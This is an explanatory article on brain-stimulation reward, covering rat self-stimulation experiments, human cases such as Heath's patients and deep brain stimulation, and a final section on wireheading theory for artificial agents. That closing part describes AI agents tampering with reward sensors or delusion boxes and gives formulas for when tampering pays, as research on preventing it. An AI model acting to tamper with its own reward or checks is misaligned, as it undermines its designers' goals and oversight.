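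This is more demanding than pressing a lever, and the rats used skills, such as climbing, that they hadn't been taught with electrodes. The experiment shows that rewarding stimulation can keep a rat moving over difficult ground and responding to instructions. It doesn't show that the rat was trying to reach the finish, since the operator did the navigating. Some pulses came before the effort rather than after it, so the stimulation served as a prompt as well as a reward.

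### How much work a reward will buy

A rat may press less because it finds the current weaker or because it finds the work harder, and counting presses doesn't show which. The reward-mountain model separates these explanations using experiments that vary both the strength of the stimulation and the work required to earn it. The share of time a rat spends working, plotted against these two variables, forms a surface that looks like the side of a mountain.

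In *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (2013), Breton, Mullett and colleagues required rats to hold down a lever for a set total time, such as ten seconds, to earn one train of stimulation pulses. A rat could let go to groom, rest or explore, but each trial lasted only long enough for a rat that held the lever throughout to earn 25 rewards, so a rat that took breaks earned fewer.

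The model first turns the pulse frequency F into a reward intensity R between 0 and 1:

R = F^g / (F^g + H^g)

H is the frequency that gives half the greatest possible intensity, and g sets how steeply intensity rises with frequency. The model then weighs R against the price P to give the share of time spent working, T:

T = R^a / (R^a + (P / Q)^a)

Q is the price at which a rat offered the most intense reward would work half the time, and a sets how sharply the rat responds to a change in the reward or its price. The full model also includes a minimum and a maximum for T, taken here as 0 and 100%.

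Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by P^a shows that the formula compares R/P, the reward per second of work, with 1/Q, which represents the appeal of everything else the rat could do. A more interesting cage lowers Q because it makes the alternatives more appealing. When a is 1, the formula is Herrnstein's rule, S / (S + E).

Suppose a made-up rat has H = 50 pulses a second, g = 4, Q = 10 seconds and a = 2. At 100 pulses a second, R is 100⁴ / (100⁴ + 50⁴), or 0.94. If the rat must work 5 seconds for each reward, T is 0.94² / (0.94² + 0.5²), or about 78%. The same calculation gives the other values.

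| Price of one reward | Time working for a strong reward (100 pulses a second) | Time working for a weak reward (50 pulses a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 78% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 47% | 20% |
| 20 seconds | 18% | 6% |

In an hour with the lever available, this rat would earn about 560 strong rewards if each took 5 seconds of work, but only about 33 if each took 20 seconds. Quadrupling the required time cuts the number of rewards about 17-fold, although the current is no weaker.

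When a rat has to work only briefly for a reward, small changes in the required time hardly matter. Drawing on earlier experiments, Breton and colleagues put the shortest work time a rat perceives at 1.75 seconds, so half a second of work feels much like one second. Above about four seconds, the perceived time matches the real time. When one quick press earns one pulse, as in most free-access experiments, the reward therefore seems to the rat about as easy to earn as a reward can be.

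Breton and colleagues tested the model on six rats by changing the length of each train of pulses from a quarter of a second to a full second. They predicted that a longer train would need fewer pulses per second to be equally rewarding, and this was true of all six rats. They also predicted that a longer train would not change how much work a rat would do for the most intense reward. This held for three rats, but the other three would work more. The researchers suggest that at some sites an electrode drives two parallel reward circuits instead of one. Train length can therefore affect how much work a rat will do, even when a higher pulse frequency could make up for a shorter train.

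### What happens when the price rises

Economists call demand inelastic if consumption falls more slowly than the price rises, so that total spending goes up. *Behavioral Economics and the Analysis of Consumption and Choice* (Hursh and Roma, 2015) gives the example of gasoline in the 1970s, when the price tripled and consumption fell by only 10%. Demand is elastic if consumption falls faster than the price rises, as it often does for luxuries. An animal works for rewards by pressing or by giving up time, so its demand is elastic if it works less in total when each reward takes more work. The made-up rat's demand for current is elastic, because its working time falls from 78% to 18%.

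Elasticity also depends on whether the animal can get the reward elsewhere. The experiment is the only source in a closed economy, while in an open economy the experimenter also supplies the reward outside the test, as when a laboratory tops up a rat's daily food. Hursh and Roma describe monkeys that had to earn all their food while the number of presses required for each pellet rose from 10 to more than 370. Over much of that range, they pressed more as the requirement rose. When they worked for saccharin-sweetened water and had other water to drink, they generally pressed less.

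Hursh and Natelson's 1981 experiment used a closed economy for both food and stimulation. As each became harder to obtain, the rats largely maintained their food intake but not their stimulation. Shizgal doubts that growing hunger explains why animals in such experiments keep working for food, since many maintain or gain weight. He suggests that they learn where to find food and work harder where there is no other source. He expects demand for stimulation to be elastic in an open economy too, but notes that no one had tested this directly.

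McMurray's rats got their daily food an hour and a half to two hours after each session, so a rat that stopped working for sugar pellets would still eat. Each reward also took only a nose-poke and a press. Under those conditions, current seemed to sustain work more reliably than sugar. Hursh and Natelson's result suggests that the rats would have given up current before food if they had needed to earn all their food and the work required for each reward had kept rising.

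### What current can replace

Two goods are substitutes if an animal readily takes more of one when the other becomes harder to get. Green and Rachlin (1991), in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, gave rats two levers, each of which delivered a reward after an unpredictable number of presses. They changed the average number of presses each lever required and measured how far the rats shifted towards the lever that required fewer. The rats shifted least when one lever delivered food and the other water. When one delivered brain stimulation and the other food or water, they shifted about as much as when both delivered brain stimulation.

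A 1994 experiment by Conover and Shizgal may explain why current can stand in for food or water when a rat chooses between rewards. They first found a strength of current that a rat liked as much as a squirt of sugar solution. They then offered the current alone or the current and the sugar together, and five of six rats preferred the combination. Shizgal argues that the two rewards could add up only if the brain measured them on a common scale, in which case current, food and water would all add to the same total value.

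Brain stimulation can thus replace food as a reward for work. Green and Rachlin measured what rats worked for as the work required for each reward changed. The stimulation supplied no energy or water, so a rat that accepts it in place of a meal still has to eat later.

### Paid work compared with free access

The experiments differ in who controls the current, what the rat has to do to get it, how often it is available and how much the rat gets each time.

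| Experiment | Who controls access | What the rat must do | How often it can be paid | Length of one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olds's pedal | The rat, at any moment | Step on the pedal | As fast as it can press, up to 7,000 times an hour | At most half a second |
| McMurray's choice task | A program that offers trials | Poke its nose into a hole and choose a lever | At most 240 times an hour | Half a second |
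| Breton's lever task | A program that sets the price | Hold the lever for the required time | At most 25 times a trial | A quarter of a second or one second |
| Talwar's guided rats | A human operator | Run, turn and climb | In training, from once every three seconds to three times a second | About a tenth of a second |

Scarcity can't fully explain the useful work. Three rewards a second would be more than 10,000 an hour, so at times the guided rats were rewarded at least as often as the fastest lever-pressers, although with shorter trains of stimulation. But they got those rewards while running a course, because the operator could withhold the current if they went the wrong way.

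None of these studies changed only one of the four conditions when moving from free access to stimulation earned by working, so comparing them can't show how much each condition contributes. The closest test of whether it matters who controls the stimulation is Rossi and Stutz's playback experiment, in which rats that got their pulses without pressing did not neglect food or water. But those rats also no longer needed to be at the lever, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of control. Breton's experiment isolates the work required and the dose more cleanly, but its only task was holding a lever.

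### Does the rat care about the task?

A guided rat can follow the operator's rule without being interested in the task. It may climb a ladder only because climbing brings stimulation, just as an employee may do a job only for the wages. If so, the stimulation makes the rat do whatever the rule requires but does not keep it engaged with the world, and the rat will stop working when the stimulation stops.

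The runway experiments support this view, since the rats soon stopped running once the lever no longer delivered stimulation. The remote-control study offers less evidence either way. In Clarke's *Here come the Ratbots*, a news report on the research, Talwar says that the rats are "not zombies" and behave like any other rats when their backpacks are off. This suggests that the training did no obvious lasting harm to their ordinary behaviour, but it is not evidence that they had come to like exploring rubble.

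A better test would let trained rats back onto the course with the current switched off and compare them with rats that had worn the backpack but received no training. Rats that had become interested in the course should explore it for longer and keep doing so over several days. Another test would deliver the current at the same average rate whatever the rat did. A rat that climbed only for the stimulation would then have no reason to continue, but an interested rat might climb anyway. Researchers could also open a shortcut that the operator had never used, to see whether the rat had learned anything about the place beyond the turns it was rewarded for making.

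Obedience may be enough for someone who only needs the rubble searched, but the quality of the work then depends on how well the operator judges it. If the operator rewards a rat for moving forward, the rat will do so even when that takes it past a survivor the operator can't see.

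## People with electrodes in reward areas

Unlike rats, people can describe what brain stimulation feels like. Doctors have been putting electrodes into reward areas of the human brain since about 1950, first in psychiatric patients in New Orleans and later in people with chronic pain, Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. A handful of these patients came to stimulate themselves compulsively. The great majority did not, but this may be because their doctors rarely gave them free use of the controls.

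### Heath's patients at Tulane

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began stimulating patients' brains four years before Olds and Milner published their work on rats. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) describes three decades of this work on about 100 patients, at first people with schizophrenia. Heath suspected that their central problem was an inability to feel pleasure, and he hoped to supply the pleasure by stimulating the septal area. In 1952 he reported that 13 of 19 patients had improved markedly or significantly. Other psychiatrists objected that he had no adequate control group and might have missed his target regions, according to a New York Review of Books review of Lone Frank's *The Pleasure Shock*. Two of the patients died of brain abscesses after the operation.

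By the early 1960s Heath's group was letting some patients stimulate their own brains. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers had labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button, then kept changing which electrode each control activated and how strong the current was. Their 1963 paper calls him "clearly nonnormal" and does not mention his consent.

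Heath published his own account of two patients in the same year, in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, one of the first papers on human self-stimulation. He concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response", so a high press count does not necessarily mean that the stimulation is pleasurable.

Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and chronic suicidal depression. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that septal stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. A second paper by Heath, quoted in Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, reports that B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200,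 1,500 and 900 times in separate three-hour sessions with a push-button device, and that he "protested each time the unit was taken from him".

In the fastest of those sessions, B-19 averaged 500 presses an hour, or about one every seven seconds. Olds's rats pressed at about the same rate with electrodes at some septal sites. We can't tell from these sessions whether B-19 would have neglected anything to keep stimulating himself, since he had little else to do during those three hours.

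Heath was trying to make B-19 heterosexual. After the self-stimulation sessions, he showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, and later he stimulated B-19's septal area while B-19 had sex with a woman Heath had paid. Heath said that B-19 then had a ten-month affair with a married woman, a claim doubted in a later review of Heath's work. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data".

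B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. He depended on Heath for treatment and knew which answers would please Heath. His descriptions of pleasure and of his changing desires are therefore poor evidence. The counts of his button presses and his protests are somewhat better evidence, because they don't rely on what he chose to tell Heath.

Other teams have stimulated the septal area to relieve pain, with milder results than Heath reported. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews two series of patients. In one, from 1967, only one of six patients got satisfactory relief. In the other, 12 of 19 got partial relief, and stronger current brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. A third researcher noted flushing and nausea. These milder results suggest that the septal area is not simply a pleasure center.

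### A pain patient with her own dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who is the nearest human counterpart to the rats that gave up food. To treat her chronic pain, surgeons had placed an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, in a nucleus that relays bodily sensation to the cortex. She could operate the stimulator herself and adjust the strength of the current with a dial.

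She soon noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the stimulator running at 75% of its maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the bursts never brought her to orgasm. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the case report's account of what followed. At the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break. Over two years she also developed attacks of anxiety, a sense of detachment from herself, bouts of compulsively drinking fluids, and "virtually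 complete inactivity".

This woman lived at home with a husband and children, could eat whenever she liked, and kept up the behaviour for years. Her behaviour therefore can't be attributed to a bare box or a half-hour timetable, which critics can cite to explain the rat results. The site is also surprising, because a sensory relay is not an obvious place to look for a reward area.

Her inactivity is harder to interpret. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, and her verbal abilities got worse, although her visual and spatial abilities improved. Running the current all day would have left her partly disabled, so some of her apparent loss of interest in her family may have been incapacity. But she could still adjust and tamper with the stimulator, so she was still able to make an effort.

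Her case shows that compulsive use can happen, but it provides almost no evidence of how often. *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes forty pain patients who received electrodes in the same sensory part of the thalamus and in a second thalamic site. Thirty-three of them continued to long-term stimulation, with an average follow-up of more than five years. The study was designed to measure pain, not compulsion. Even if a careful search had found no compulsive user among the 33, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of patients).

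### Patients who asked for more

Deep brain stimulation now usually runs continuously. A battery-powered stimulator under the skin below the collarbone sends pulses to the electrodes, and a clinician sets the strength of the pulses. Patients can't trigger the pulses themselves, but they can ask the clinician for stronger stimulation.

A 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues discussed him in a 2012 paper called "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts the voltage tests. After a battery change, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10. He rated his well-being 2 and his anxiety 8 at 1 volt, and 3 and 6 at 2 volts. At 4 volts his well-being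 reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. "It's like being high on drugs," he said. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

They agreed on 3 volts, where he felt more or less normal. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man gave in. Some time later he stopped coming to his check-ups.

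This man had a favourite dose and found the next one up unpleasant. He made his request while on the moderate setting and dropped it after an argument. His preference was fairly orderly, but nobody knows whether it would have stayed that way if he had been given a dial like the pain patient's.

One reason Synofzik gave the man for refusing was that moods need room to move in both directions, so that he could experience good events as good. Good news can't lift the mood of a person whose well-being is already at 10 out of 10. Constant maximum happiness would therefore no longer reflect how well things were going, even for someone who enjoyed every minute of it.

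Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses a starker version of the request, made to the psychiatrist Damiaan Denys. His patient was a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose symptoms had not improved after surgery. At one setting of the device she suddenly felt very happy, and she asked him to leave it there "because I finally feel well". Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off. Her mood had improved while the symptoms the treatment was meant to relieve had not, which is decoupling in a human patient. Denys could see this only because he was tracking her symptoms separately from her mood.

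Schermer doubts that doctors can settle such cases just by appealing to the goals of medicine, which are broad enough to include well-being. She worries that feeling good is not the same as doing well, and that the stimulation itself may cause a patient to ask for more. The second worry applies less to the German man's request than to the young woman's, because he made it at a setting that left his mood near normal.

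Stimulating reward areas can also increase a person's interest in the world. A 59-year-old Dutchman had electrodes implanted in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, and after about six weeks he could better resist his compulsions. According to The New York Review of Books, he also fell in love with Johnny Cash's music, which he had never paid attention to before, and listened to nothing else. He lost interest in it when the stimulator's batteries ran down and regained it when the power was restored. His behaviour towards people also changed, and his wife was less pleased with those changes.

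Koivuniemi and Otto mention two more patients of this kind. One received accumbens stimulation for an anxiety disorder, which did not improve, but his dependence on alcohol largely went away. The other was a normally reserved man with epilepsy. Within half a minute of doctors stimulating his caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain, he was talking more than twice as much, and he went on to joke and sing loudly. In all of these patients, someone else controlled the current and nothing the patients did earned them another pulse, so the stimulation could change their mood and tastes without training them to operate a device.

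### Parkinson's disease

Most people with deep brain stimulation have it for movement disorders. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Stimulating it can also strongly affect mood. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 52-year-old man who felt "giddiness and euphoria" when a clinician raised one electrode contact to 3 volts, and felt it more strongly at 3.5. The urge to laugh was so overwhelming that he couldn't speak.

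A few such patients have found ways to give themselves a pleasant feeling. Mind Hacks mentions a 2005 case report of a man who discovered that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he grew fond of. His pleasure came from the switching, even though the device is designed to run steadily. *Self‐stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, diDonato and colleagues, 2006) may describe the same man.

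Researchers have looked more systematically for impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, sex, shopping or eating. These would be a sign that the current had disturbed how patients pursue ordinary rewards, though they are not self-stimulation. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* reports that 67% of the centres in one research network had seen new cases after surgery. This figure doesn't show what share of patients were affected, because a centre with one case counts as much as a centre with twenty. Only 13% of the centres used consistent, formal methods to look for such disorders.

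Patients who already have an impulse-control disorder often improve after surgery. In one large study, the disorder cleared up in 69% of them. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* that most studies report fewer diagnosed disorders after surgery than before.

Impulse-control disorders may improve after surgery because of lower doses of dopamine drugs rather than the current. These drugs cause such disorders, and surgery usually lets doctors cut the dose. A 2026 review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, cites a year-long comparison of patients who had surgery with patients who did not. The comparison found no significant long-term difference in severity, and lower drug doses accounted for much of the early improvement.

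### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others argue that compulsive use of an electrode doesn't prove intense pleasure. They distinguish "wanting", the pull that makes someone pursue a thing, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but if separate brain processes produce them, one can grow without the other.

The dopamine drugs provide some of the best human evidence. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* notes that people with untreated Parkinson's disease are less prone than others to drug abuse and behavioural addictions, but that up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges. Some patients crave their medication, L-Dopa, and take far more than prescribed, even visiting several neurologists to get extra prescriptions. The craving can continue, and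 even intensify, just after a dose, which counts against researchers' initial assumption that these patients were escaping withdrawal. They do not necessarily like the drug more than other Parkinson's patients do.

Depression shows roughly the reverse of the pattern in the Parkinson's patients, whose wanting increased while their liking stayed the same. Pallikaras and Shizgal review studies in which depressed people rated the taste of sugar solutions about as highly as people who had never been depressed. Yet depressed people are less willing to make an effort for larger rewards, so their wanting seems to decrease without a change in liking, at least for sweet tastes. Either pattern would be hard to explain if a single process produced both wanting and liking.

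This evidence is limited because it relies on people's own ratings of liking. One patient's 7 may be another's 5, and pleasure in sugar water may not represent pleasure in music or company. But the distinction between wanting and liking also fits the basic learning rule, which has no term for enjoyment. If an electrode delivers the signal that drives learning, a person can come to press more often whether or not they enjoy it much.

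The pain patient probably began because she liked the sensations. Later she begged people to take the stimulator away and then demanded it back. She may have come to want the stimulation more than she liked it, or she may have still enjoyed it but feared what it was doing to her. We can't tell which from her reported words. By contrast, the German man on 4 volts gave his pleasure the highest possible score and still accepted a lower setting.

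### Treating depression

Doctors who treat depression with brain stimulation disagree about whether to stimulate the reward system. The neurologist Helen Mayberg instead targets area 25, a patch of cortex near the base of the brain that is overactive in depressed people. She sees depression as an active, painful process and uses the current to quieten it. Her first patient, in 2003, reported "a sudden feeling of great, great calm" on the operating table, but lost it as soon as the current stopped. The lasting benefit came gradually over months and, according to Mayberg, had nothing to do with euphoria. Her group reported on six patients in 2005. In a series of 20 patients that her collaborator Andres Lozano and colleagues published in 2008, 12 had responded after six months and 7 were in remission.

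Thomas Schlaepfer and Volker Coenen, at the University of Bonn, stimulate the medial forebrain bundle instead. Most of Rossi and Stutz's self-depriving rats had their electrodes there too. Schlaepfer regards the loss of pleasure and desire as the central symptom of depression, so the treatment is meant to restore a patient's drive to pursue things. Mayberg told Nautilus that anyone who stimulates the reward system "will wind up with people who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer answered that his group had never seen even mild mania in these patients, and that the worst reaction to too high a current was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

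If Schlaepfer is right, stimulating the same site that rats will neglect food to stimulate can help depressed people. Pallikaras and Shizgal find this less paradoxical than it sounds. They call the rat working for stimulation a "mirror image of depression", because it expects good things and exerts itself to get them, while a depressed person does neither. The patients also receive stimulation regardless of what they do. Rats that received it this way in the playback test kept their appetite.

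In several studies without a blinded comparison, a substantial share of patients with severe, treatment-resistant depression improved quickly with stimulation and stayed better. In some case reports, the depression returned soon after the current stopped and lifted again when it resumed. But as of 2022, according to Pallikaras and Shizgal, the longer randomised trials had found no clear difference between real stimulation and sham stimulation, in which patients have the electrodes but receive no current. Surgery, close attention from a specialist team and a patient's hopes could all produce some improvement, and the sham comparison controls for these effects. The strong early results are promising, but they remain unconfirmed until a trial finds a clear difference between real and sham stimulation.

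Evidence from stimulant drugs suggests that lasting relief, if it is real, is more than a prolonged high. These drugs boost dopamine and lift mood quickly, but the lift soon fades, and adding an extended-release stimulant to other treatment for resistant depression did not improve results in a randomised trial. Pallikaras and Shizgal suspect that fibres other than dopamine fibres are partly responsible for the relief. They also suggest measuring how patients pursue rewards before stimulation, during it and in any pause. This would directly test for renewed engagement, which a mood questionnaire might not distinguish from a pleasant feeling.

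### How common is compulsion?

Schermer wrote in 2011 that more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's disease, tremor or dystonia, a disorder of muscle contraction. The two reports of self-stimulation in Parkinson's disease together describe one or two people. If there were two, that is about 1 reported case per 17,500 people with electrodes.

The denominator of that fraction is wrong because it includes patients who couldn't have become compulsive users. Compulsive use requires an electrode in a place where current feels good, a dose high enough for the patient to feel, and some way for the patient to trigger it. Surgeons choose most sites for their effect on movement, and clinicians set most doses below the level of euphoria. The numerator is also doubtful, since doctors who don't ask about a patient's private use of a stimulator won't hear of it, and not every case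 gets published. Nobody has measured how much these problems distort the rate, but invented figures can illustrate the scale.

| Patients able to give themselves a pleasant dose | Share of cases that doctors publish | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 35,000 | All | 0.006% |
| 1 in 100 (350 people) | All | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 (350 people) | 1 in 10 | 6% |

The true figure could lie outside this range. The low published rate comes from patients whose doctors mostly controlled the stimulation, and two of those doctors refused a happy patient's request. A one-volt change was enough to take the German man from his ordinary mood to a perfect score.

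Heath sent some of his patients home with portable stimulators in the 1960s. We would learn more about free access from a record of how often they used them, and of what happened to their work and families, than we do from the 35,000. Doctors could more safely test the disagreement between Mayberg and Schlaepfer about demands for more current. They could give patients a dial with a narrow range around the therapeutic dose, log every adjustment, and see whether the settings gradually rise over a year or settle.

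## What theory predicts for artificial agents

Unlike the brains of the rats and patients, an artificial agent has a designer, who decides what it predicts and how it chooses. Theorists can therefore try to work out from the design alone whether the agent will take control of its own reward. Early papers concluded that any sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent would. Later critics replied that the agents people actually train do not choose the way those papers assumed.

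### The argument for wireheading

The classic argument has four premises:

1. The agent can predict how much reward each of its possible actions will bring.
2. One of those actions changes the reward signal directly.
3. That action brings more reward than the task does.
4. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

An agent that meets all four will act on the signal, without any fault in its reasoning. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They write the value it assigns to an action a as

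V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

B(s | a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a leads to world state s. B(r | s) is its estimate of the probability of observing reward r in that state, and the sum runs over all states and rewards.

Suppose the agent expects to win 60% of its chess games. Playing honestly is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1), or 0.2. It could instead spend the game tampering with its sensor to make it always report a win. If the agent expects this to work 90% of the time, and the sensor to report a loss otherwise, tampering is worth 0.8. With these payoffs, the agent prefers tampering whenever it thinks tampering is more likely to succeed than honest play.

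A weak agent may play chess only because it hasn't thought of the sensor or can't reach it. Greater ability makes the first three premises more likely to hold, so the argument seems to get stronger as agents improve. But most of the later dispute is about the premise that an agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. This premise describes the agent's design, and greater ability doesn't make it true.

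### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of idealised agent would deceive themselves if they could. They based their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents with different aims in a thought experiment where every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, and the program can turn the observation into any other. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

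| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets the observed reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing, as soon as possible, that it has reached a goal | Feeds itself the observations that mark success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a sequence it can easily predict |
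| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Avoids using it constantly |

The reward-seeking agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because it yields the full reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get perfect reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

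P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the honest task gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box works, and if the average is 0.9, by the time it is 91% sure. A more rewarding task can delay the switch to the box but can't prevent it unless the task gives the maximum reward.

Success loses half its value to the goal-seeking agent with every step of delay. If the agent can use the box to fake success in one step but would need five to reach the real goal, it will use the box once P exceeds 2^(1−5), or about 6%.

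The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it learns nothing about the outside world from a delusion box, which can only return what the agent programmed into it. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit artificial general intelligence best, since the agent does what its designers built it to do. But it is built to learn, so someone who wanted clean floors would get an agent that investigates everything in the house, even if that means flooding it.

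Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" because they could not prove every result rigorously. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as confident in the box as the argument requires, which a real agent might never do.

### Early simulations

Two small studies from 2019 tested the theory in simulated worlds. In one, Majha and colleagues used a scaled-down version of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures. The agent moved around square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide, looking for a dispenser that gave a reward with a fixed probability. It received a large penalty for bumping into a wall and a smaller one for each move. A blue tile let it wirehead. In one version, stepping on the tile set the reward signal to about 10^16 from then on. In others, the tile rewrote the reward function so that every state gave the maximum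 reward, or changed the agent's observations so that it seemed to be surrounded by gold.

The agents sometimes missed this opportunity when their computing power was limited, but they wireheaded consistently when the researchers made them plan far enough ahead. This confirms that a planner will take the tile if its design satisfies the four premises. Because the researchers built those premises into the simulation, the result can't show whether training would produce an agent that chooses this way.

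Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated something closer to addiction. They drew on a 2004 model by the neuroscientist David Redish, in which an animal normally stops learning once it predicts its rewards correctly. But a drug such as cocaine produces a dopamine surge that no prediction can cancel, so the animal keeps raising the value it places on the drug.

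Their own experiment used the game Snake on a grid of 64 squares. The player steers a snake towards seeds, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or its own tail. An ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one square longer. A "drug" seed gave a larger reward but made the snake several squares longer, which made the rest of the game harder. Agents trained with drug seeds scored well below agents for which those seeds did nothing. They ate slightly more drug seeds than ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant.

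The study also derives a condition that should guarantee addiction:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L

Here k is the ratio of a drug seed's reward to an ordinary seed's, γ is the agent's discount on future reward, n² is the number of squares, and L is the snake's starting length. With the study's values of γ = 0.9, n² = 64 and L = 4, the drug would have to give more than 55 times as much reward as an ordinary seed. The strongest drug in the experiment gave six times as much. Behzadan and colleagues report that this setting met their condition, but their formula gives 5.6 for it and the condition requires more than 60, so the experiment did not test the condition.

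The drug seed also gave exactly the reward the designers had set. The agents did not tamper with any measurement, so the study is better evidence about short-sighted learning than about wireheading.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

One proposed repair is to stop the agent from caring about the signal at all. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving agents a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each state of the world as the agent models it. The value of an action then becomes

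V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

where u(s) is the score of state s. The reward r no longer appears. If the chess agent scores won boards at 1 and lost boards at −1, honest play is still worth 0.2. Tampering with the sensor is worth −1, because the agent neglects its game and loses, whatever the sensor reports.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to the decision not to take methamphetamine. He expects that addiction would end his concern for his health and family, and he judges that future by what matters to him now. Hibbard accepts that the proposal requires an accurate model of the world, but thinks an agent with a bad model would come to harm in simpler ways first, for example by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

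Majha and colleagues raise a different objection. A cleaning agent rewarded for believing the room is tidy could edit the belief stored in its memory, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that always concludes the room is tidy. This objection applies if the agent tries to maximise a number computed from its future beliefs, but not if it uses its present model to predict the actual state of the room, because that model predicts that the dirt will still be there after the edit. A builder would therefore have to be careful about which quantity the agent maximises.

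The larger difficulty is writing the utility function u. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is hard for a vague aim such as making people happy. If the agent's model is a neural network, its designers may not know which internal pattern represents a won game.

#### A constraint on actions

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of a reward signal while removing the incentive to tamper with it. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to learn and act on.

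This alone gives no protection, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. Suppose the chess agent gives a probability of 2/3 to the hypothesis that a lost game is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis allows that reward for a lost game, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. It foresees this and values the plan at 1, whereas a neutral position is worth 0 under either hypothesis.

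Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to forbid any action that fails a consistency test. For every state s to which the action might lead, and every reward r, the agent's beliefs must satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will show r. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the correct reward, according to the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. In the rigged game, the agent is certain that the sensor will show 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the correct reward. Because these probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor this way. If it loses without rigging the sensor, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

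"Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" proves that the value of any permitted action depends only on the states it leads to and on what the agent already believes about the utility function, so manipulating the evidence can't raise that value. The designer therefore doesn't need to list the forbidden kinds of tampering, which would be very difficult for an agent that can invent new ones.

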